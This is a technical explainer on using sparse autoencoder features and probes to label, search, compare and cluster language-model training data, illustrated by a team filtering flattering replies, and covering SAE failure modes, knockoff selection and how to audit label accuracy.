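Yes-or-no labels require a rule for when a feature counts as present. The paper describes its rule in one place as at least one active token and in another as more than one. Under the looser rule, the reply above is labelled "cooking" because the cooking feature activates weakly on "sources". The stricter rule removes that label and keeps the other three. Long replies have more chances to pick up such stray labels, so a team comparing long replies with short ones may also want to set a minimum activation strength.

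Storing the labels takes little space. Yes-or-no labels for 100,000 replies fill about 0.8 gigabytes at one bit per feature, and the maximum strengths fill about 13 gigabytes at two bytes each.

### Naming the features

Jiang and colleagues use a language model to name features. For each feature, they give the model ten passages that activate it and ten that don't, with the active tokens marked. They instruct the model to also consider the words before each marked token, because the feature may be responding to a pattern that began earlier.

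Names also need testing. Peng and colleagues describe a common method, in which a language model marks which texts contain the named concept and the researcher compares those marks with how strongly the feature activates on each text. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) used such a test to measure how much the choice of name matters. They generated ten names for each of 20 features that predicted star ratings in Yelp restaurant reviews. They scored every name by F1, which combines precision and recall, on 100 reviews that activated the feature strongly and 100 that activated it weakly. Across the features, the median F1 was 0.79 for the best name and 0.53 for the worst.

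Better names also made better labels. When a language model used them to label 10,000 new reviews, the best names together explained 76% of the variation in star ratings, and the worst explained 61%. One feature's best name, about disputes over bills or refunds, explained 10% of the variation alone. Its worst name, about a restaurant responding to a complaint, explained almost none.

The passages used to name a feature affect how specific the name is. On Wikipedia articles, Movva and colleagues found that using only the top tenth of activating texts made names too narrow. For example, a feature for European leaders could get a name about Napoleon. They widened the range to the top fifth, and note that the right level of detail depends on what the practitioner needs. Even a name that passes testing can mislead, and a feature can miss examples that its name seems to cover.

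### Finding examples that match a query

Researchers can use the feature names to search the dataset for a property. To find flattery, they might enter the query "the reply praises the user's work more than it deserves". An embedding model finds the feature names closest to the query, and a language model can then drop irrelevant features and rank the rest. Each document's score is a weighted sum of its strengths on the selected features. Jiang and colleagues found that putting nearly all the weight on the top feature worked poorly, because individual names are narrow and imprecise.

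They tested this search on six collections of 10,000 texts, with 30 to 50 queries for each, and had a language model judge which texts matched each query. They scored the results by average precision. For each matching text, this measure takes the share of results up to and including that text that match, then averages these shares. If a query has two matching texts, at ranks 1 and 4, its average precision is (1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. The table gives the mean over all queries. The rival method had a language model write example phrases for each query and then searched for texts with similar embeddings.

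| Texts | SAE features | Embeddings with example phrases | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 0.361 | 0.412 | 0.470 |
| Chat responses | 0.418 | 0.373 | 0.476 |
| Reasoning traces | 0.409 | 0.333 | 0.396 |
| The Pile (mixed web text, papers and code) | 0.443 | 0.446 | 0.530 |
| Biology abstracts | 0.529 | 0.524 | 0.585 |
| Short stories | 0.468 | 0.406 | 0.496 |

SAE features were clearly better on three collections, about as good on two and worse on chat prompts. Combining the two methods gave the best result on five of the six. Jiang and colleagues chose the settings for both methods using these same collections, so all the scores may be somewhat too high.

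The SAE search gained most over embeddings on properties that a text has but doesn't mention. When the target was responses stuck in a repetitive loop, ordinary embeddings returned text about loops and memory problems, while the SAE search returned text that repeated itself. Its average precision was 0.532, against 0.129 for embeddings with example phrases. The SAE search did worse on brief responses, scoring 0.434 against 0.657. Its top feature there was named for instructions that ask for brevity rather than for brief replies. A search for flattery could similarly return conversations about flattery, so the team should read the top results before trusting the scores.

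### Comparing two sets of text

With yes-or-no labels, the team can find out how two datasets differ without deciding in advance what to look for. For each feature, it subtracts the share of documents with that label in one dataset from the share in the other. When Jiang and colleagues compared one dataset with several others, they subtracted the highest share among the others, which leaves only what is distinctive about the target dataset. The team could compare the replies that its probe flagged with the rest. If the biggest differences were in features for essays or exclamation marks, the probe might have learned to detect those instead of flattery.

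Jiang and colleagues first tried this on datasets with known differences. One test used 500 chat responses that GPT-4o had rewritten in 13 tones, such as casual or organised. The other compared film descriptions from one genre with descriptions from outside it. GPT-5 then rated how closely the top five features matched the true difference, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same). The features averaged 0.80 on tones and 0.75 on genres. When GPT-5 read both datasets and described the main difference itself, it scored 0.78 on tones and 0.90 on genres, so the SAE did slightly better on tones and clearly worse on genres.

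They then compared chatbots on 1,000 prompts. They took up to 200 features with the largest differences, renamed them, and had a language model merge them into at most ten hypotheses per comparison. A language-model judge checked each hypothesis against every response. Grok-4 asked users for more context 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, the next highest model. Gemini 2.5 Pro opened with an eager "Of course!" or something similar 51 points more often than the next highest model. The method can also compare a model before and after fine-tuning. LLaVA-Next, which was fine-tuned from Vicuna-7B, was dismissive or sarcastic 5 percentage points more often than Vicuna.

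On average, these hypotheses described larger differences than those from two pipelines in which a language model read the responses directly. The advantage was less consistent when only two models were compared. In that case, the SAE hypotheses were about as likely to hold up as the language model's, and they covered a similar or slightly smaller share of the target model's distinctive responses.

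The SAE uses fewer tokens than these pipelines partly because Goodfire had already named the features. If naming one feature takes a 1,000-token prompt, naming all 65,536 would take about 66 million tokens, more than twice as many as any language-model pipeline used in any of the comparisons. A team that has to name a whole dictionary itself would need to reuse it many times to save tokens overall.

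### Finding concepts that occur together

Some problems in training data lie in a combination of concepts. Praise is harmless in a dataset where it follows good work, but a model could learn something odd if praise appeared only in replies about poetry. Jiang and colleagues look for such combinations with normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(*i*, *j*) = log[*P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*)*P*(*j*))] / −log *P*(*i*, *j*)

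Here *P*(*i*) is the share of documents with feature *i*, and *P*(*i*, *j*) is the share with both features. A value of 0 means the two features occur together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means they always occur together. If 100 of 1,000 replies discuss poetry and 50 contain praise, about 5 would be expected to do both by chance. If 40 do both, the NPMI is about 0.65.

A dictionary of 65,536 features has more than two billion pairs, and many are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet". Jiang and colleagues therefore keep pairs with high normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) whose names have dissimilar embeddings. They also drop features for punctuation or grammar, and pairs that respond to the same token. People still have to read examples from the remaining pairs to see what they have in common.

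To test the method, the researchers added ten texts with a planted pattern to 990 texts from the Pile. The patterns were Croatian text with many emojis, baseball rules explained in slang, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The SAE method recovered all three. In a larger test, they split a 10,000-text corpus into ten batches and asked a language model to list up to ten correlations in each. When 1% of the texts had the planted pattern, the model found the baseball slang in all ten batches but the Croatian emojis in only one. At 0.2%, it missed both patterns in every batch. The comparison slightly favours the SAE, because the researchers used keywords to search its long list of pairs for patterns they already knew, while the language model could list at most ten correlations per batch.

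This is also how Jiang and colleagues traced Tülu 3's habit of writing "I hope it is correct" to its supervised fine-tuning data. In 10,000 examples from that data, features for maths, lists and LaTeX (a notation for formulas) in the prompts tended to occur with features for "hope" in the responses, and the researchers found the phrase by reading those examples. Tülu 3's developers had told the model that generated these answers to include the phrase as part of the format, though it isn't clear that they meant Tülu 3 to learn it. A language model that searched the same data for correlations didn't find the pattern.

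To find out what triggered the phrase, Jiang and colleagues compared groups of training examples and identified five prompt features that might be responsible. They then wrote new prompts that varied these features and ran Tülu 3 on them. The model tended to add the phrase when a maths problem had several parts and involved a character, and it did the same for some coding problems of that form. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model but different fine-tuning data, never used the phrase. This is good evidence that Tülu 3 learned the behaviour from its training data, though the researchers didn't retrain the model without those examples.

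### Grouping by style instead of topic

The same labels can be used to group documents. Jiang and colleagues measure the similarity of two documents by dividing the number of labels they share by the number of distinct labels across both. Two documents that share 3 of 12 distinct labels have a similarity of 0.25. A clustering algorithm then groups documents with high similarity. To group by tone, one keeps only the features whose names relate to tone, which greatly reduces the influence of topic. Ordinary embeddings grouped the set of 960 news paragraphs mainly by topic, while this method could also group them by sentiment, time frame or writing style.

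They also grouped 1,000 solutions to school maths problems. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by content, such as money or travel times. The 500 SAE features closest to "step by step reasoning" grouped them by how the writer explained the steps. Solutions in one group used "first" and "then", those in another used "so" and "since", and those in a third just gave the calculations. To check the groups, a language model assigned each solution to a group using only the groups' descriptions. Its assignments matched the original ones for 55% to 75% of the solutions in each of the SAE groups, compared with 42% to 98% for the embedding groups.

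Neither the method nor ordinary embeddings recovered positive and negative sentiment in tweets, or emotions such as sadness and surprise. Jiang and colleagues point out that an SAE isn't trained to measure similarity. If its dictionary has many features for sadness and few for surprise, the algorithm may split sad texts into several groups before it separates them from texts expressing surprise. Grouping by praise-related features might similarly separate praise for essays from praise for code, with honest praise and flattery mixed together in each group.

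### Training an SAE on whole texts

Movva and colleagues train the SAE on text embeddings instead of token activations. Their method, HypotheSAEs, looks for concepts that predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline. An OpenAI embedding model turns each text into 1,536 numbers, and they train a small top-k SAE on the embeddings of the dataset they want to study. They then choose the features that predict the outcome by minimising

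(1/*N*)‖*y* − *Zβ*‖² + *λ*‖*β*‖₁

Here *y* holds the outcomes of the *N* texts, *Z* holds the strength of each feature on each text, and *β* gives each feature a weight. This method is called the lasso, and its penalty sets most of the weights to exactly zero. Movva and colleagues adjust *λ* until the number of remaining features equals the number of hypotheses they want, and then a language model names those features. For our team, *y* could be a judge's flattery scores for a few thousand replies, and the method would list what tends to accompany flattery in those replies.

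When an SAE is applied to a single embedding of the whole text, there are no token activations to pool, but the SAE can't show which words activated a feature. A top-k SAE of this kind also gives each text at most *k* labels, while a token-level SAE can activate a hundred or more features on every token. A flattering sentence in a long reply may therefore get no label, especially if the embedding mostly reflects the topic.

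The dictionary can be far smaller because it only has to describe one dataset. Movva and colleagues used between 32 and 4,096 features, with *k* between 4 and 32. In their example of restaurant reviews, an SAE with 16 features might have one for price, while one with 32 might have separate features for high and low prices. Raising *k* from 4 to 8 might add a minor property such as the number of exclamation marks. Larger values give more detail but also more features that are redundant or hard to interpret.

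Movva and colleagues used their method, HypotheSAEs, to generate 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets, covering news headlines, Yelp reviews and US congressional speeches. On held-out texts, 45 of the 60 hypotheses were statistically significant predictors when tested together, compared with 20 to 24 for each of three other methods. One of those methods predicted Yelp ratings slightly better, but its strongest hypotheses were essentially that unhappy customers give low ratings. HypotheSAEs instead identified complaints about food poisoning and dishonest business practices.

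The method took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, at January 2025 prices, on 114,000 excerpts from the speeches. Two methods in which a language model read the training examples cost $11 and $70 on a sample of only 20,000. Without the step that checks the names, the cost fell from $1.29 to $0.15, and 14 of the 20 hypotheses were significant instead of 15.

A feature can predict the outcome well and still lead to a poor hypothesis if its name is wrong. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this loss for outcomes between 0 and 1. Let *S* be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a label. Replacing the feature with its name changes *S* by at most

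(1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(*P*(name absent), *P*(feature inactive))

where precision and recall measure how well the name and the feature agree. Suppose a feature has an *S* of 0.30, and both the feature and its name apply to 10% of texts. If precision and recall are at least 0.85, the loss is at most 0.15/0.9, or about 0.17, so the named concept still has an *S* of at least 0.13. If either falls to 0.6, the possible loss is 0.44 and the formula guarantees nothing.

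Teams can also look for predictors with an SAE trained on other people's text, as *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) does. The list of possible hypotheses is then fixed before anyone looks at the new data, but it is very long. If a team tested all 61,521 named features in Goodfire's SAE at the usual 5% significance level, about 3,000 would pass by chance even if none were related to the outcome. Movva and colleagues avoid most of this problem by selecting 20 features on one part of the data and testing them on another, with a stricter threshold of 0.25%.

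A feature that passes may still be only a proxy for something else. If flattering replies are longer than others, for example, features for long lists and detailed explanations could predict flattery. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step so that researchers can control for variables they name. Controlling for reply length would leave features that help predict flattery among replies of similar length.

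## How autoencoder features mislabel examples

Suppose a team removes every reply that activates an SAE feature named "praise for the user's work". Some flattering replies may stay in the data because the feature responds to only some kinds of praise. The filter may also remove harmless replies because the name fits only the feature's strongest activations. An SAE trained from a different random starting point might select different replies. These faults are hard to see in the few top-activating examples that people usually check.

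### One concept spread over several features

An SAE with a larger dictionary often replaces a general feature with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that becomes separate features for commas, full stops and question marks. Each new feature may be easy to interpret, but the dictionary no longer has one for punctuation in general. The paper cites an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which only a third of the features in a doubled dictionary represented new concepts, while the rest covered concepts similar to those in the smaller dictionary.

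Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied splitting with a concept whose correct label is always known, the first letter of a word. They used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. One SAE had separate features for words starting with lower-case and capital L. To detect splits, they fitted a classifier to the single best feature, then to the best two, and so on. They counted a split when adding a feature raised F1 by more than 0.03, and in clear cases F1 rose by 0.05 to 0.1. Splits were more common in SAEs with fewer active features per token.

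The flattery team can run this check on a few hundred replies with trusted labels. Suppose 40% of the flattering replies praise essays, 35% praise code and 25% praise poems, and the SAE has a perfectly accurate feature for each. Labelling with the essay feature alone would miss 60% of the flattering replies and give an F1 of 0.57. Adding the code feature would raise the F1 to 0.86.

### General features with gaps

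In feature absorption, a general feature remains in the dictionary but does not activate where a more specific feature activates instead, because training favours using few features. Suppose (1, 0) is the direction for praise and (0, 1) is a direction that appears only when the praise is for code, so that praise for code has the activation (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions needs both at strength 1 to reproduce that activation, for a penalty of 2*λ*. If the second direction is (0.71, 0.71) instead, that feature alone can reproduce (1, 1) at a strength of 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41*λ*. The "praise" feature then activates on praise for essays but not on praise for code.

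Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained an SAE on artificial data with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when a specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the SAE's version of the general feature did not activate whenever the specific one was present.

In one Gemma Scope SAE, a feature for words starting with S had an F1 of 0.81 but did not activate on "short", although a linear probe classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A feature for the word "short" activated instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe's direction was 0.12, about a fifth of the main feature's, but it activated about five times as strongly as the main feature does when active. It therefore supplied a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Switching this feature off strongly affected the model's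 ability to name the first letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the feature, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, with more in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature clearly takes its place.

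If a team removes a "praise" group with such a gap, all the praise for code stays in its data. To look for gaps, the team can train a probe for the same concept and read the replies that the probe flags but the feature misses. If most of these replies share a topic or a word, and another feature activates on them, absorption is the likely explanation. Misses with nothing in common suggest a different problem.

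### Names that fit only the strongest activations

A feature's name usually comes from a few passages that activate it strongly, but a yes-or-no label may apply that name to every passage that activates it at all. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, ran 4,096 sentences from film reviews through a small model, Pythia-70M. The feature most closely tied to the reviewers' sentiment was active on 74% of the sentences, or about 3,000 of them. Seven of the ten features most closely tied to sentiment were active on more than half. Even if the ten sentences that activate such a feature most strongly share a clear theme, the other 3,000 probably don't.

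Small dictionaries can also mix concepts in one feature. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) describes a feature from a 4,096-feature SAE trained on text embeddings. It activates on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and a question about the robots in the *Transformers* films. A name based on the mathematical examples would be wrong for the rest.

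To check for this, the team can sort the replies that activate a feature into five bands by activation strength and have a judge check whether the feature's name fits a sample from each band. If the name fits nearly all replies in the top band and few in the bottom one, the label needs a minimum activation strength. This check goes further than much published work. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024), for example, covers neurons that predict particular words and leaves activations below each neuron's maximum range for later research.

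### Names that hold on one corpus

A feature's name can fit all of its top examples in one corpus and none in another. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied single neurons in BERT, an early language model. In questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as a stadium deal. In novels, they described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

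Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets made up of the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, compared with 14% of randomly drawn sets. But they found patterns about as often, in 82% of sets, when the sentences were chosen using random directions in BERT's activation space instead of neurons. Across the four corpora, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

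Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the corpora, which occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore come from a different region in each corpus. Sentences close together in this space also tend to be similar, so even a meaningless direction can have top examples with a common theme.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* argues that a varied corpus lowers the risk, since a neuron that behaves consistently across several kinds of text is less likely to reflect the quirks of one. Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons and random directions, so their figure of 2.5 patterns may not apply to SAE features. But a team that downloads an SAE with ready-made names faces a similar risk, because those names are usually based on different text from its own. If the strongest examples in the team's data share a clear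 theme that does not match the published name, it has reason to doubt that name.

### Features that miss matching texts

A feature's sensitivity is the probability that it activates on texts similar to those that activated it before. To measure this, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, collected 15 activating passages for each feature and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. A feature that activates on seven of the ten has a sensitivity of 0.7. Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity, but the test also detects failures to activate that have no obvious explanation.

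They applied it to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features. Of 1,347 features whose names scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. A high score for the name therefore did not guarantee that the feature would activate on most matching texts.

To rule out bad writing as the cause, Tian and colleagues had people compare 62 of the passages that failed to activate a feature with ones that had activated it. The annotators rated 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that had activated the feature.

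Average sensitivity was between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 features and between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. A typical feature is probably less sensitive than this, because the test excluded features that were rare or that stopped activating when the researchers shortened the passages. Those made up 51% of features in the smaller SAEs and 79% in the largest.

A team that picks features by name may also lose more than these figures suggest. When Tian and colleagues added automatically written descriptions to the prompt, the new passages were less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general. For instance, a feature for praise of student essays might be named "praise". The team can run the test twice, once with passages modelled on the feature's examples and once with passages written from its name alone. If only the second set fails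 to activate the feature, the name is too broad.

### Different features from a different random seed

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. The training objective has many about equally good solutions, and the starting weights affect which one the SAE reaches. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed. They matched each feature in one SAE with its closest counterpart in the other and counted it as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the two encoder directions and between the two decoder directions. Only 42% of features were shared in SAEs with 32,768 features trained on the small model Pythia 160M, and 30% were shared in SAEs with about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B.

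Training more SAEs reduced the number of unmatched features only slowly. When nine SAEs were trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features had names that scored well. The name of one that responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations scored 0.865 on a test where the average was 0.72.

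Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on GPT-2. A typical feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, but the dictionaries were smaller and a match required only similar decoder directions. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8%.

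The unstable features often responded to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. GPT-5 distinguished stable features from unstable ones with 88% accuracy using only their descriptions, so a team with only one SAE can use descriptions as a rough warning of instability. A name that scores well is weak evidence of stability, because when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, many features still had such names but few recurred across seeds.

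For grouping, this means that two analysts with equally good SAEs can divide the same dataset differently. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) mentions the months of the year as a concept that models may place on a circle. Suppose each analyst's SAE has four features for this circle and can use only one at a time. The first analyst's features point at January, April, July and October, and the second's point at February, May, August and November. In both SAEs, four months lie exactly on a feature and the other eight lie 30 degrees from one, so the reconstruction error is the same. But the first analyst finds a group for December to February and calls it "winter", while the second finds one for January to March and calls it "first quarter". If each removes that group, only the second analyst loses the texts about March.

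Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this kind of ambiguity. Unstable features rarely recurred individually, but together they spanned much the same region of activation space in every SAE. When the researchers created artificial data with 20 of 100 known features in a single plane, SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, while those in the plane reappeared in only about 25% of runs.

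Both studies compare features rather than groups of documents, so the effect on groups could be larger or smaller. The team can measure it by labelling its replies with a second SAE, trained from a different seed, and checking how much the corresponding groups overlap. A group that appears with only one of the SAEs would need other evidence before the team builds a filter on it.

Hindupur and colleagues show that the type of SAE also matters, because each type suits concepts arranged in a particular way. Top-k SAEs, for example, use the same number of features for every input, so they work poorly when some concepts need more dimensions than others. Their experiments used artificial data, small models trained on formal languages, and an image model, so the size of the effect on ordinary text is unclear.

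Peng and colleagues' results on text embeddings are more encouraging. About 70% of the feature directions in their 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in every larger SAE they trained, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different data shared 26% to 59% of their directions. But 70% of 4,096 is only about 2,900 features, so it is unclear how many of the other features in the largest SAE are equally dependable.

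### Training a better dictionary

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, are designed to prevent absorption. Bussmann and colleagues train a series of nested dictionaries at once by minimising

Σₘ ‖*a* − *â*ₘ‖²

where *â*ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* features only, and *m* takes several values up to the size of the full dictionary. General features tend to end up among the first. If "praise" were silent on praise for code, the smallest dictionary would reconstruct those replies badly, because it has no separate feature for them.

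On artificial data, general features in the Matryoshka SAE stayed active alongside specific ones, while those in a standard SAE did not. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption and made better classifiers, but their reconstruction was slightly worse. However, Tian and colleagues found that the average sensitivity of Matryoshka SAEs also fell as the dictionary grew.

Allowing more active features per token can help too. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the best feature for words starting with "a" got worse as the dictionary grew, then improved again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many features per token as the largest. But in Gerasimov and colleagues' top-k SAEs, raising the number of active features from 32 to 80 raised the unstable share from 5.3% to 11.8%.

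The table compares four of their SAE types at similar numbers of active features. Hierarchical top-k trains one dictionary to work with several values of *k*, and JumpReLU learns a minimum strength for each feature.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Hierarchical top-k | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
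| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| Top-k | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE is by far the most stable type, but it reconstructs activations least accurately. In Tian and colleagues' tests, ReLU SAEs were also among the least sensitive. A team that chose one for its stability might get groups that recur but omit many matching replies.

Gerasimov and colleagues avoided the loss in reconstruction by combining several top-k SAEs. They pooled the features from different seeds, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary top-k SAE and explained nearly as much variance. The method requires training several SAEs, though a modest number was enough.

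### Merging and renaming features

Teams with a ready-made SAE can still repair some labels. If a concept has split into several features, a team can merge them by taking the highest strength among them or by fitting a small classifier to all of them. Chanin and colleagues' classifier for words starting with L had a clearly higher F1 when it could use both the upper- and lower-case features. If the label only had to record whether a text mentions a month, merging would also settle the disagreement about months, since both analysts' merged groups would cover the whole year. Merging works less well against absorption, because the missing cases may be spread over many narrow features like the one for "short".

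If a feature's name came from another corpus, a team can correct it by renaming the feature based on examples from its own data. Movva and colleagues compared ten names per feature and showed how much a better name can improve the labels. But renaming doesn't change the activations, so a feature that misses praise for code will still miss it under a more accurate name.

### Controlling false discoveries with knockoffs

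A team that searches thousands of features can test its findings on held-out data and also limit false discoveries with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the features. The copies have the same correlations with one another as the originals, but they carry no information about the labels beyond what the originals contain. Enkhbayar uses knockoffs to control the expected share of selected features that were selected by chance.

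The next step is to fit a logistic regression to the originals and copies together, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero. Each feature *j* then gets the score

*W*ⱼ = |*β*ⱼ| − |*β̃*ⱼ|

where *β*ⱼ is the weight of the original and *β̃*ⱼ that of its copy. An irrelevant feature is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of features at or below −*t* therefore gives an estimate of how many irrelevant ones score at or above *t*. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below *q*, the method chooses the smallest *t* for which

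(1 + number with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*

Enkhbayar tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features on the film-review sentences, with *q* set to 0.1, and the method selected 129. At most 11 features can therefore have scored below the negative threshold, since (1 + 11)/129 is about 0.09.

The guarantee applies to the average over many repetitions, so more than 10% of these 129 features could be false discoveries. It also requires copies that closely imitate the real features. Enkhbayar drew the copies from a normal distribution, although SAE feature strengths are never negative and are often exactly zero.

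Enkhbayar's test measures whether a feature adds information beyond the other features. When a concept is split between two features, the test can reject one because the other already carries the same information. It therefore does not establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the features carry no signal about sentiment. The method also doesn't check whether a feature's name is right.

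## Testing the labels and choosing a labelling method

Whichever method a team uses to score its 100,000 replies for flattery, it has to read a sample of them to find out how many of the high-scoring replies are flattering and how many flattering replies scored low. It can use the same sample to find out which method works best on its own data.

### Auditing the scores

The team should sort all the replies by score, divide them into bands and draw a random sample from every band, because reading only the highest-scoring replies would show how many are false alarms but wouldn't reveal any misses. The bands can be narrower at the top, where most of the flattery should be. Whoever labels the sample should see the replies in shuffled order, without their scores. Multiplying the share of flattering replies in each sample by the size of its band estimates the number of flattering replies in that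 band, as in this invented example.

| Score band | Replies in band | Replies read | Flattering replies found | Estimated total in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 1,000 | 200 | 110 | 550 |
| Next 4% | 4,000 | 200 | 15 | 300 |
| Next 15% | 15,000 | 200 | 2 | 150 |
| Bottom 80% | 80,000 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

If the team flags the top two bands, it flags 5,000 replies, of which about 850 are flattering, so precision is 17% and recall is 85%. If it flags only the top band, precision and recall are both 55%.

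The recall estimate is much less certain than the precision estimate because the bottom band is so large. The team found no flattery in 200 replies from that band, but the true share could still be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence). That would mean 1,200 more flattering replies, and recall could be as low as 39%. If the team reads 2,000 replies from the band and still finds none, the upper limit drops to about 120 flattering replies, and recall is at least 76% if the other estimates are right.

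A language-model judge can save some of the 30-plus hours a person needs to read 2,000 replies, but a person should still read everything it flags in the low bands. A judge that wrongly flags 2.7% of harmless replies, as Rosser and Lee's did, would report about 54 flattering replies in a sample of 2,000 that contains none. Scaled up to the whole band, that would be about 2,160 false reports. To find out how much flattery the judge misses, the team can compare its labels with a person's in the top band, where there are plenty of flattering replies.

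The judge also needs a clear rubric. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for methods of detecting concepts and steering models towards them, has a judge write a short explanation and then rate a concept's presence in the text as 0 (absent), 1 (minimal or awkward) or 2 (full). A rubric for flattery would also need to include a check on whether the praise is deserved.

Several judges can agree and still be wrong. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences from CoLA, a dataset that labels sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The majority vote differed from 25% of the labels. In an earlier check by CoLA's creators, native English speakers had disagreed with only 13%, so some of the models' majority votes may have been wrong.

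The audit sample has to be separate from the probe's training data. Teams with very few positive examples may feel they can't spare any for testing. For that reason, Tyagi and Heimersheim didn't set any aside for tuning their probes. An audit eases the shortage by finding new positives, 127 in the example above. The team can add these to the training data for the next version of the probe, but then needs a fresh sample to test that version.

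### Setting a threshold from the cost of errors

Let *c*₁ be the cost of flagging a harmless reply and *c*₂ the cost of leaving a flattering one in the data. If a share *p* of the replies in a band are flattering, flagging the band is worthwhile when *p* *c*₂ > (1 − *p*) *c*₁, or

*p* > *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

If leaving in a flattering reply is nine times as bad as losing a harmless one, the team should flag bands in which more than 10% of replies are flattering. The top band is well above that threshold at 55%, but the second is below it at 7.5%. The two bands together have a precision of 17%, which would hide the second band's low share, so the team has to judge each band separately. The sample is too small to settle whether the second band's true share is below 10%, because 15 flattering replies out of 200 are compatible with anywhere from about 5% to 12%. Reading more replies from that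 band would be the best use of the team's time.

How much a false alarm matters depends on what happens to flagged replies. If a person reads each one, a false alarm wastes about a minute. If the team deletes them automatically, a false alarm hardly matters in a set of 100,000 unless the errors are concentrated in one kind of reply, such as warm feedback on good essays. The harm from a missed reply is harder to estimate because it depends on how much that reply would change the model.

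### Why a good AUC can hide poor precision

Suppose the team moves on to a million replies, of which 1% are flattering, and has two probes that both find 90% of the flattery. One has a false-positive rate of 5% and the other a rate of 1%. With *π* as the share of flattering replies, *r* as recall and *f* as the false-positive rate,

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

| | 5% false-positive rate | 1% false-positive rate |
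|---|---|---|
| Flattering replies flagged | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| Harmless replies flagged | 49,500 | 9,900 |
| Total flagged | 58,500 | 18,900 |
| Precision | 15% | 48% |
| Precision on a test set that is half flattering | 95% | 99% |

Most of what either probe flags in the real data is harmless, even though both probes look excellent on a balanced test set. The first probe also produces three times as much text to review as the second.

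AUC can hide the difference too. It is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, from 0% to 100%. False-positive rates below 1% take up only a hundredth of the curve's width, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC. Suppose the first probe's recall rises steadily to 90% at a false-positive rate of 5%, while the second probe's rises steadily to 90% at 1% and stays there until 5%. If both curves then rise steadily to 100%, the AUCs are 0.925 and 0.943, a small gap for a threefold difference in precision.

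Tyagi and Heimersheim tested their probes on balanced data, but they reported recall at a 1% false-positive rate as well as AUC. A team can put that recall into the formula above, along with its own estimate of *π* from the audit.

### Probes and SAE features compared

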